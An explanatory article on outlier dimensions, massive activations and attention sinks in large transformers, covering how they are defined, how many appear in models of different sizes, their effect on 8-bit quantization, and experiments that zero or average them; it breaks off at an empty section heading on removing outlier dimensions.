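# Outlier dimensions and massive activations in large transformers

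## What outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks are

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. As it processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. Most are small, but in trained models a few are tens or even thousands of times larger than the rest. Researchers have described two kinds of these large activations. An *outlier dimension* is a coordinate of the model's internal vectors whose values are large at many tokens (words or pieces of words) and in many layers. A *massive activation* is one enormous value at a single token. Massive activations often occur alongside an *attention sink*, which is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives much of the model's attention regardless of its meaning.

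Researchers already knew of oversized dimensions in smaller models such as BERT when *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) linked them to model size and to the failure of 8-bit arithmetic in large models. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2023) named the attention sink, and *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) then described the single enormous values. The subject matters to engineers who want to store and run models in fewer bits, and to researchers who try to work out what a model is computing from its activations.

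### The table that a transformer carries

A language model first cuts its text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters (trained numbers), the vocabulary has 32,000 entries and each vector has 4,096 numbers. A text of 100 tokens becomes a table of 100 rows and 4,096 columns, and the table keeps that shape throughout the network. The vector the model keeps for each token is called the *residual stream*. A *dimension* is one column of the table, which some papers call a channel or feature.

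LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Every block computes a table of corrections and adds it to the residual stream. Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step as

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i)),$$

where $H_i$ is the table that enters block $i$ and $F_i$ is the block's own computation. Because blocks only ever add, the table at any depth equals the starting table plus the sum of all block outputs so far. A large number that one block adds will therefore stay in its cell until some later block adds a number of similar size and opposite sign.

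The feed-forward block works on each row separately. It multiplies the row by weight matrices to get a longer vector, typically three or four times as long, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result back down to the original length. Information passes between rows only in the attention block. There, several attention heads work in parallel (32 per layer in LLaMA2-7B), and each head computes three shorter vectors from every row: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token $j$ up to and including $i$, and rescales it to get a score $s_{ij}$. A mask hides later tokens, since the model's task is to predict them. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

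$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

The head's output for token $i$ is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these weights. The weights for each token are all positive and sum to 1, so a head cannot give low weight to everything. Lowering the weight on one token raises the total weight on the others. For the first token the sum has only one term, so its weight on itself is always 1.

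RMSNorm, in the first formula, rescales a row to a fixed length before the block uses it. For a row $h$ with $d$ dimensions,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

Trained models also multiply each dimension by a learned gain, which the formula leaves out because the next weight matrix can absorb it. With 4,096 dimensions, the rescaled row always has length 64. If every value in a row is 0.2, about the median magnitude that Mingjie Sun and colleagues measured in LLaMA2-7B, RMSNorm turns each one into 1. If one value is instead 2,000, about the size of the largest activation they found there, it comes out as 64 and every 0.2 comes out as roughly 0.006. The block still receives numbers of manageable size, but the one large value has pushed the rest of the row close to zero.

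In this design, called *pre-norm*, the network normalizes each block's input but not the residual stream itself. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) compare it with post-norm, in which the network normalizes the sum after adding each block's output. Because pre-norm, which most large language models use, doesn't rescale the residual stream between blocks, it puts no limit on how large a cell of the stream can grow.

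### A column, a cell and a row

The table below shows part of the residual stream at one middle layer for a text of four tokens. The numbers are invented, but their sizes are realistic.

| Token | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | Dim. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 0.2 | −9.1 | 0.4 | 2,000 | −0.3 |
| carry | −0.5 | −7.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| silt | 0.1 | −8.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| downstream | 0.3 | −7.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

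Dimension 2 is large for every token. If this is true in enough layers, it is an outlier dimension. The 2,000 is a massive activation, and the other values in its column are ordinary. "Rivers" would be an attention sink if the other three tokens attended mostly to it. The residual stream does not show this directly, so we need a second set of tables, one for each head, containing the attention weights $a_{ij}$.

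Most later work on outlier dimensions starts from the criterion of Dettmers and colleagues, who call them outlier features. A dimension qualifies if it has values of magnitude 6 or more in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. They chose 6 because handling every dimension with values that large in higher precision stopped 8-bit arithmetic from worsening perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They set the other two thresholds so that the rule would pick out exactly one dimension in their smallest model, which has 125 million parameters. The next most prominent dimension in that model had large values in only one layer. These thresholds are sensible, but somewhat different ones would give somewhat different counts.

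Mingjie Sun and colleagues define a massive activation as one whose magnitude is above 100 and at least, or around, 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same table. They call this definition loose. In one table from LLaMA2-13B, the two largest values are 1,264 and 781 and the third is 51, so almost any cutoff would select the same two. The cutoff matters more in LLaMA2-7B, where the top four values run from 2,622 down to 477 and the fifth is 157, which is above 100 and nearly 800 times the median of 0.2. Sun and colleagues count at most four massive activations in that model. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same two conditions but requires at least 1,000 times the median.

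The two criteria also apply to values from different parts of the model. Dettmers and colleagues look at the inputs to matrix multiplications, because 8-bit arithmetic has to represent them, and in a pre-norm model most of those inputs have already passed through normalization. Mingjie Sun and colleagues look at the residual stream itself. Ignoring the learned gains, a value of 6 after RMSNorm is six times the root-mean-square of its row, whereas a 6 in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B is about thirty times the median. Counts from the two settings are therefore not directly comparable.

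Mingjie Sun and colleagues checked whether outlier dimensions and massive activations are the same phenomenon in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They counted a dimension as an outlier only if it met the outlier-dimension criterion on more than 90 of 100 text sequences. They found 10 outlier dimensions in the smaller model and 25 in the larger one, and none of these held massive activations.

Part of that result follows from the definitions. In these models, massive activations occur on only one or two tokens. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, the length used to locate them, two tokens make up about 0.05% of the positions, far below the required 6%, so massive activations alone can't make a column an outlier dimension. The check also shows that the columns containing them are not large across many other tokens, though they easily could have been.

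In at least one other model, the two do seem to overlap. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, plotted the residual stream of the 350-million-parameter GPT2-Medium. The same few dimensions were large at every token position, with the most extreme values at the first. They did not apply either set of cutoffs, so the comparison is rough, but it is reason enough to treat the non-overlap as a finding about two Llama models rather than a general rule. The distinction still holds. As Kaul and colleagues point out, attention to the first token might explain the extreme values there, but it would not explain the large values at all the other tokens.

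A model can also have an outlier dimension without massive activations. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found no massive activations in MAE ViT-L, a vision transformer whose tokens are image patches, but its dimension 927 had uniformly large values at every token.

Attention sinks need a separate criterion because they concern attention weights. Xiao and colleagues found them while trying to save memory by letting a model attend only to its most recent tokens. With a window of 1,024 recent tokens, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a long book was 5,158. When they kept the book's first four tokens along with the 1,020 most recent ones, perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so the model depended on having tokens at the start but hardly on their content. They attribute this to the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even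 when the head finds nothing relevant, and to the fact that nearly every later token can attend to the first tokens.

Gu and colleagues measure how common attention sinks are. For each head, they average the weight that all tokens in a sequence give to the first token, and they say that the head has a sink if the average exceeds 0.3. They use sequences of 64 tokens, for which perfectly even attention would give an average of about 0.07. The *sink ratio* is the share of heads, across all layers, that have a sink. It was 99% in LLaMA3-8B and 77% in GPT2-XL. Gu and colleagues concede that the 0.3 threshold has no principled basis. The measure also tends to fall as sequences get longer, so sink ratios are comparable only at a fixed length.

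*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, gives a test for tokens instead of heads. A token counts as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds some large multiple of the average, for example 1,000 times. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so the average total is 1 and no token can receive more than the length of the sequence. With a multiple of 1,000, the test therefore cannot find a sink in any text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. Su and colleagues also require that the token carry little information, since a token may receive a lot of attention because it matters.

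In the best-known claim in this literature, Dettmers and colleagues reported that outlier dimensions abruptly spread to every layer at about 6.7 billion parameters. This threshold applies only to outlier dimensions. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found massive activations in GPT-2, whose smaller versions have well under a billion parameters, and Gu and colleagues detected attention sinks in a model with 14 million.

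Outlier dimensions and massive activations are easy to confuse because published papers describe their relationship differently. Shangwen Sun and colleagues, who call massive activations *spikes*, credit their first identification in language models to the 2022 work on outlier dimensions. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) presents massive activations as a sharper version of the same observation. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two but notes that both cause problems in low-precision arithmetic.

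### Quantization and privileged bases

*Quantization* means storing or multiplying numbers in few bits, for instance as whole numbers from −127 to 127 instead of 16-bit decimals. A group of values shares one scale, which converts between the whole numbers and the originals. The most common method sets the scale by the largest magnitude in the group, so one very large value causes the others to be rounded more coarsely. Which values lose precision depends on whether the large values fill a column or occupy a single cell, and on whether the groups follow the rows of the table or its columns.

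A *privileged basis* is a set of coordinate axes that a network treats differently from arbitrary directions. Outlier dimensions and massive activations line up with individual axes of the residual stream. The additions that build up the stream don't favor these axes, and if a model's normalization has no separate gain for each dimension, one could rotate all the vectors, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get the same output. A large value could then just as well lie along a diagonal direction, spread thinly over thousands of dimensions, so something in the architecture or the training must set the individual axes apart.

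## Counting outlier dimensions in models of different sizes

### Early sightings in BERT-sized models

Researchers first described outlier dimensions in BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, and in closely related models such as RoBERTa. These models have at most a few hundred million parameters, so a model doesn't need billions to have outlier dimensions.

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, ran movie reviews and Quora questions through BERT-base and RoBERTa-base and noted which of the 768 dimensions held the most extreme values in each vector. In BERT-base, dimension 557 held the lowest value in 96.6% of about 3.7 million vectors. In RoBERTa-base, dimension 588 held the highest value in every vector, and dimension 77 held the lowest in 88% of them.

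Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked for outlier dimensions in the weights instead of the activations. Each BERT layer ends in a LayerNorm, which is similar to RMSNorm but also subtracts the mean. It multiplies each dimension by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. They called a dimension an outlier if its scaling factor and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. They found two outliers each in BERT-small, BERT-medium, BERT-base and RoBERTa, and three each in BERT-large and multilingual BERT. They had to loosen the rule for RoBERTa and BERT-large, so the counts are not strictly comparable, but they hardly change with model size within this family.

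The two teams agree on dimensions 77 and 588 in RoBERTa-base. In BERT-base, Kovaleva and colleagues found dimensions 308 and 381, not 557. They note that copies of BERT-base from different repositories have outliers in different positions, which may explain the mismatch. The number of outlier dimensions can also differ between training runs of the same design. The BERT-medium they trained developed one, while the published BERT-medium has two.

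Both early explanations concerned the input. Luo and colleagues attributed the outliers to positional embeddings, the vectors that encode a token's position in the text. A RoBERTa-base they trained without these embeddings had no outlier dimensions. But it had a perplexity of 354, compared with 4.3 for the normal version, so they were comparing a working language model with one that had learned very little.

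Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found that the values in BERT's outlier dimensions correlate with how common a token is in the training data. They then trained BERT-medium three times, and in one run they replaced many occurrences of common tokens with rare ones. Disabling the worst outlier dimension lowered accuracy on a sentence-pair task by 2.4 points in the model from that run, and by 12.7 and 31.8 points in the other two. They acknowledge that the model trained on altered data was worse overall, which could account for part of the difference. They also found no outliers in a protein model and an audio model, both of which have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens.

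### The 2022 survey

Dettmers and colleagues studied how outlier dimensions change as models grow. They examined ten trained models: four GPT-2 models from OpenAI, five models that Meta AI trained with its Fairseq software, and GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI. They chose models from three software frameworks to make sure that the outliers weren't caused by a bug in one of them.

The table lists the results by model size. The last column gives the median magnitude of the large values in each model's most common outlier dimension.

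| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Token positions affected | Median magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | 7 |
| Fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | 23 |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | 6 |
| Fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | 21 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | 9 |
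| Fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | 16 |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | 17 |
| Fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | 40 |
| Fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | 58 |

These counts use the criterion given earlier (magnitude 6, 25% of layers, 6% of token positions), which Dettmers and colleagues tuned to leave one outlier dimension in a 125-million-parameter model. In the detailed results, however, the 125-million-parameter Fairseq model has two outlier dimensions. The model with one is the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, whose outlier dimension exactly meets the layer and token-position thresholds.

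LLM.int8() reports that outlier dimensions become much more widespread between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. In the main text, the share of affected layers rises from 65% to 100% and the share of affected token positions from 35% to 75%. The detailed results give slightly lower starting values of 62% and 28%. Ordinary 8-bit quantization begins to fail at about the same model size.

In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a sequence of 2,048 tokens produces about 150,000 large values across the network, all in 6 of the model's 4,096 dimensions. Within each of these six dimensions, the large values all have the same sign. Values in the other dimensions usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5.

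The claim about 6.7 billion parameters concerns how far outlier dimensions spread, not when they first appear. In a blog post about the survey, Dettmers describes the change as one of coordination between layers. Models with 125 million parameters already have outliers, mainly at the inputs to attention. In somewhat larger models, outliers also occur at the inputs to feed-forward blocks, but the dimension that holds them can differ between layers and between batches of text. Between 2.7 and 6 billion parameters, about 60% of layers have their outliers in the same dimension, and at 6.7 billion all of them do.

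### The same models plotted against perplexity

Dettmers and colleagues also plotted the results against each model's perplexity on C4, a collection of web text. The share of affected layers appears to follow a smooth exponential curve as perplexity falls, and they conclude that there is "nothing sudden about emergence". They add that the number of outlier dimensions rises with every drop in perplexity, but not with every increase in size. They suggest that size is only one of several factors, along with the amount and quality of the training data.

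Both readings come from the same paper, but the second has received much less attention. Dettmers combines them in his blog post, where he defines emergence as a gradual change that then undergoes a sudden phase shift.

The counts support the perplexity reading fairly well. The number of outlier dimensions never falls as perplexity improves, although "strictly" is too strong, because four models with perplexities between 26.0 and 21.0 all have two, and GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter Fairseq model both have six. When the models are ordered by size, the number falls only once, from four in the 1.3-billion-parameter Fairseq model to two in the slightly larger GPT-2, which has a much worse perplexity (21.0 against 15.9). The smallest Fairseq model and the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 also have the same number of outlier dimensions and almost the same perplexity, though the GPT-2 model is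 nearly three times as large.

Both comparisons are between different model families, so something else about the Fairseq models could be responsible. Within a single family, size and perplexity can't be separated as explanations, because perplexity falls every time size goes up. Perplexity on C4 is also an imperfect measure for comparing families. C4 comes from the Common Crawl web archive, as does some of the Fairseq training data, and models tend to predict text better when it resembles their training data.

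The evidence that outlier dimensions spread smoothly across layers is weaker than the evidence that their number changes smoothly. As perplexity falls from 15.9 to 13.8, the share of affected layers drops from 64% to 52% and then returns to 62%. It reaches 100% at a perplexity of 13.3. These points don't rule out an exponential curve, which also becomes steep at its end, but the smooth lines in the paper's plots are interpolations between the measured models. Ten models, with only two beyond the rise to 100%, are too few to distinguish a steep curve from a jump.

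In his blog post, Dettmers reports that outlier magnitudes grow from about 15 in a 6-billion-parameter model to about 60 in a 13-billion one, and are around 95 in OPT-66B, a later model from Meta AI. They grow fourfold when the model roughly doubles in size, but only by a factor of 1.6 when it then becomes five times larger, so he infers that the rapid growth is temporary. He lists this among results that were too difficult to verify robustly for the paper and asks readers to treat them with caution.

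That caution seems right. The first two figures are close to the survey's medians for GPT-J and the 13-billion Fairseq model, so the three points probably come from three different model families. Within the Fairseq family, the median magnitude falls from 23 to 21 to 16 before rising to 40 and 58.

### Two training runs on either side of the jump

The jump from 62% to 100% of layers between the 6-billion and 6.7-billion-parameter models could also be due either to size or to other differences between the models. The smaller model is GPT-J and the larger one is from Fairseq. They differ in size by about 12%, but they also come from different organizations, which used different software and training data.

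Comparing the pair at the smaller end gives a rough idea of how much the model family can matter. Outliers affect 64% of layers in the 1.3-billion-parameter Fairseq model and 41% in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. This gap is 23 percentage points, compared with 38 at the supposed threshold. For token positions, the gap is 12 points between the smaller pair and 47 at the threshold. On this evidence, the model family could account for a good part of the jump in layers, but probably not for all of the jump in token positions.

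The comparison is clearer among the Fairseq models alone. From smallest to largest, the shares of affected layers are 25%, 64%, 52%, 100% and 100%, and the shares of token positions are 22%, 47%, 18%, 75% and 73%. Both shares still increase greatly between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. The survey includes no Fairseq model between those sizes, so the increase could be abrupt or spread over the whole interval.

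The series also reverses once, between 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, where the share of layers drops by 12 percentage points and the share of token positions by 29. This should not happen if size alone set the spread. Dettmers and colleagues report no error bars because their measurement gives the same result every time for a given model. But training is not repeatable in the same way, and with one model at each size, nobody can tell how much two 6.7-billion-parameter models trained with the same recipe would differ.

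The survey shows only that, in one model family, outlier dimensions were far more widespread at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters than at 2.7 billion and below. The 6.7 billion figure is just the size of the next model tested above 2.7 billion.

### What the cut-offs do to the curve

The criterion affects the shape of the curve. Under the 25% rule, a dimension counts only if it is large in at least a quarter of the layers, so the share of affected layers can't be lower than 25% for any model that has an outlier dimension. This cut-off is the starting point in the paper's introduction, which describes large features as first appearing in about 25% of layers and then spreading. The curve also can't go above 100%, so it has to flatten once every layer is affected.

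The second effect comes from the fixed magnitude cut-off of 6. Suppose that the magnitudes in one dimension follow a bell curve across tokens, with a standard deviation of 2. If their average is 3, about 7% of tokens exceed 6. The share rises to 31% at an average of 5, 69% at 7, and 93% at 9. A fixed cut-off can therefore make steady growth in magnitude look like an abrupt change.

The choice of cut-off probably matters for the GPT-2 models. The median magnitude of their large values is between 6 and 9, so many of these values are only just above the cut-off. Raising it to 10 would exclude most of them but barely change the counts for the two largest Fairseq models, which would make the overall rise look steeper.

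The choice of cut-off is a less convincing explanation of the step at 6 billion parameters. In GPT-J's most common outlier dimension, three-quarters of the values that count as outliers are above 14, more than twice the cut-off of 6. GPT-J differs from the 6.7-billion-parameter model mainly in how many layers and tokens have such values, and a modest change to the cut-off would not remove that difference. However, the published quartiles cover only one dimension per model and don't show how many values fall just short of 6.

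The cut-off of 6 also fits some models better than others. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) applied the same criterion to another set of models, including many variants with 6 billion parameters, and found no outlier dimensions in any of them. The researchers then lowered the cut-off until their smallest fully trained model, with 410 million parameters, had exactly one. At that value, 4.2, most of the variants still had none. A cut-off based on each model's own mean and standard deviation didn't produce a clear trend either. The difference probably comes from how the models were trained, which retraining experiments can test more directly.

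### Counts in later models

Mingjie Sun and colleagues counted 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. These counts are higher than the 6 and 7 in the Fairseq models of similar size, even though Sun and colleagues used a stricter version of the 2022 rule. The same basic criterion has given zero, 6 and 10 outlier dimensions in models from different families with between 6 and 7 billion parameters.

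The number of outlier dimensions also varies among much larger models. *GLM-130B* (2022) reports that up to 30% of the dimensions in its 130-billion-parameter Chinese and English model may contain outliers, compared with very few in the larger OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B. Yet in any one vector of GLM-130B, 99.98% of the values are below 6 and only about two dimensions are extreme. The simplest explanation for both figures is that the large values are in different dimensions in different vectors. If so, a count that requires the same dimension to be large at many tokens and in many layers could be far below 30%.

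Other studies define outlier dimensions differently, so their totals are not comparable with those above, but each can still show whether the count changes with model size. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) covers only the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It ranks all the values in that layer by magnitude and counts a dimension as an outlier if its median value is in the top 1%. This relative cut-off limits outliers to 2% of dimensions, because each must have at least half of its values in the top 1%.

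The number of outlier dimensions Macocco and colleagues found ranges from 4 in OPT-13B to 38 in Qwen-14B. Models of nearly the same size can differ by a factor of six, as OLMo2-13B has 24 and OPT-13B has 4. Mistral-7B is the smallest model but has one of the higher counts, 28, while Llama3-8B has 12. They also found that most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, so many would probably fail the 2022 requirement about layers.

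Counts in small models are just as irregular. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) identifies outlier dimensions by how much their values vary, so a dimension with a large but constant value would not count. It lists 2 outlier dimensions in Pythia-70M, 35 in Pythia-160M and 11 in Pythia-410M, three models from one family. Further training on particular tasks changed the totals more than size did. BERT went from 2 to 62 and Pythia-410M from 11 to 129, while Pythia-160M dropped from 35 to 27.

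Quantization results also provide indirect evidence, though not a count of outlier dimensions. *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024) reports that Command-R, a model with 35 billion parameters, tolerates simple quantization well. It adds that findings from older models such as OPT-6.7B may not apply to newer ones. If every model above 6.7 billion parameters had outliers like those in the 2022 survey, simple quantization should have damaged Command-R.

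The only direct attempt to repeat the survey across many newer models appears to be a blog post by someone writing as arb8020. The post covers five dense Qwen3 models, in which every token passes through all the weights, and seven mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so the number of active parameters is much smaller than the total. For each model, arb8020 ran 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens and applied the 2022 thresholds to the normalized inputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks.

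| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Outliers reported | Layers affected | Token positions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | all | 9,212 | 32.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | all | 16,563 | 30.3% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | all | 1,042 | 34.8% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | all | 777 | 32.3% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14B | all | 985 | 31.4% | 79.0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7B | 1.3B | 49 | 29.5% | 13.6% |
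| GPT-OSS-20B | 21B | 3.6B | 1,465 | 38.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 30.5B | 3.3B | 110 | 35.5% | 45.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47B | 12.9B | 4,635 | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 80B | 3.0B | 504 | 57.5% | 35.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106B | 12.0B | 459 | 63.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117B | 5.1B | 1,695 | 33.1% | 50.0% |

In the dense Qwen3 models, the share of affected layers stays between 30% and 35% from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with no jump near 7 billion. Perplexity falls from 22.3 to 9.0 over the same range, so the share also doesn't show the smooth rise that the second reading predicts. arb8020 sees basically no pattern in the mixture-of-experts models. That may be slightly too dismissive, because the share tends to rise with total size across the six smallest. But it drops to 33% in the largest, and the seven models come from several families.

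The post covers twelve models, includes published code, and lists several limitations, including that it tests only one dense family and that the GPT-OSS models had most of their weights in a 4-bit format. But it is one person's unreviewed work, and the counts are hard to interpret. Qwen3-1.7B has only 2,048 dimensions, so the 16,563 reported for it can't be the number of distinct outlier dimensions. The post doesn't define the figure. If it adds up the outliers from all 16 sequences, about half of the dimensions in the two smallest models would qualify in a typical sequence, which is too many for the cut-off to be identifying unusual dimensions.

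Part of the reason may be where the activations are measured. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* traces channel-wise outliers, its name for outlier dimensions, to the normalization step, and finds that the learned rescaling in that step adds more of them. Large rescaling weights could therefore push many dimensions past a fixed cut-off of 6 even if the model's residual stream contained no extreme values.

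The averages are also hard to compare, because the 2022 figures describe at most seven dimensions per model, whereas the Qwen3 figures cover hundreds or thousands of reported outliers, most of which must lie close to the 25% minimum. If seven of the 985 outliers in Qwen3-14B were present in every layer and the rest in 31% of layers on average, the overall average would be 31.5%. A handful of dimensions that behaved exactly like those in the 6.7-billion-parameter Fairseq model would therefore barely change the average. The post is good evidence that the 2022 criterion, applied as written, doesn't reproduce the jump in Qwen3. But the share of layers would have to be reported for each dimension separately to show whether a few dimensions still spread to every layer as these models grow.

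## Locating massive activations in trained models and removing them

Massive activations are easier to count than outlier dimensions because they are much larger than the values around them. Mingjie Sun and colleagues looked for them in 25 trained language models. For the main measurements, they used 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens from RedPajama, an open collection of training text, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same definition to 18 models, including several newer ones.

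### Layers, dimensions and tokens

LLaMA2-7B has at most four massive activations, all in dimensions 1415 and 2533. They occur at the first token and at the first period or line break. If the text has no period or line break, only the two at the first token occur.

These values appear in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and fade in the last layers. Layer 2 must therefore add almost the whole value at once, and the last layers must cancel it. *House of Cards* (2024) traces the addition to the feed-forward block. In LLaMA2-13B the values appear at layer 4, and in LLaMA2-70B at layer 9. In Phi-2 and the OPT models they build up over many layers instead. Owen and colleagues found that the largest values in Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma-3 models keep growing with depth, possibly because these models normalize the output of each block as well as its input.

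In each model, massive activations appear in the same few dimensions whatever the text. These are dimensions 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B, and 2070 and 3398 in Mixtral-8x7B. Massive activations also appear in dimension 2070 in Mistral-7B, so Mingjie Sun and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's developers started from Mistral's weights. Fine-tuning for chat leaves the positions and values largely unchanged, although in Mixtral the massive activations at line breaks disappear.

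The tokens vary more between models. Mingjie Sun and colleagues describe three patterns:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and first period or line break | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
| First token, punctuation, and words with little meaning, such as "and", "from" and "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

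Each of the three sizes of LLaMA2 follows a different pattern, and the 13-billion-parameter model has the simplest, so the number of affected tokens doesn't grow steadily with size. Mingjie Sun and colleagues suggest that the first token suits these values because every later token can attend to it, and that punctuation suits them too because it carries little meaning. This is plausible, but Owen and colleagues also found massive activations at words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models.

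Whether and where massive activations appear also depends on how the text begins. Many models are meant to receive a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the first word. Mingjie Sun and colleagues left it out by default. When they added it, the positions of the massive activations stayed the same in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, but some moved to the BOS token in Mixtral. *House of Cards* reports that in Mistral-7B an ordinary first token doesn't always have massive activations, but the BOS token does. When the BOS token is present, the first punctuation mark no longer has them. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when the text began with the BOS token.

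### How much the values vary between texts

Across the 100 sequences, the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest averaged −1,507, with a standard deviation of 83. Both standard deviations are about 5.5% of the average's magnitude. In LLaMA2-13B the figure is only about 1%. The value at a position of median magnitude in LLaMA2-7B had a standard deviation of 0.3, which is larger than its average of 0.2.

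A standard deviation of 141 is still about 700 times the median magnitude, so the values are constant only relative to their own size. Relative variation is probably what matters, since RMSNorm rescales the row before it enters a block. If the two large values grow or shrink by the same percentage, RMSNorm cancels nearly all of the change. The two values do vary by similar percentages, which is consistent with this, but the published figures don't show whether they rise and fall together.

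### Setting the values to zero or to their average

To test whether the massive activations matter, Mingjie Sun and colleagues changed them while the model was running. They intervened once, at the layer where the values first appear, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. In one experiment they set the massive activations to zero, and in another they set each one to its own average over 100 RedPajama sequences.

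The table gives perplexity on three text datasets and average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks that the models answered without worked examples.

| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
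| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Three of the question sets have two possible answers per question and the other two usually have four, so random guessing would average about 40%. With the massive activations set to zero, both models score no better than that. The infinite perplexity is probably due to limited numerical precision. When Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaMA2-7B, they measured a perplexity of about 9,000 on WikiText. A model that gave equal probability to all 32,000 vocabulary entries would have a perplexity of 32,000, so either result means the model can barely predict text.

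The two interventions are informative because they remove different things. A massive activation in a text $x$ can be written as

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x),$$

where $\mu$ is its average over many texts and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation in this one. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads, setting a value to zero removes both parts, while setting it to the average removes only the deviation. If we had only the zero experiment, the massive activations might carry information about the text. If we had only the average experiment, they might have no effect at all. Together, the results indicate that the deviation hardly matters and that the model depends on having something close to $\mu$ in those cells.

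Mingjie Sun and colleagues therefore compare massive activations to biases, the constants $b$ that many networks add in a step such as $y = Wx + b$. They found the same pattern in CLIP ViT-L, a vision transformer. Setting its two largest activations to zero greatly lowered accuracy on images, but setting them to their averages did not.

Evidence from other models also supports the view that massive activations act as constants. Owen and colleagues replaced the values with averages, using one average for massive activations at the first token and another for those elsewhere. This changed perplexity by less than 2% in nearly every model. The clearest exceptions were two Gemma-3 models without the BOS token. In the 12-billion-parameter model, perplexity on C4 rose from 24.9 to 26.8, so some of the variation in the values seems to matter there.

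### Removing whole outlier dimensions

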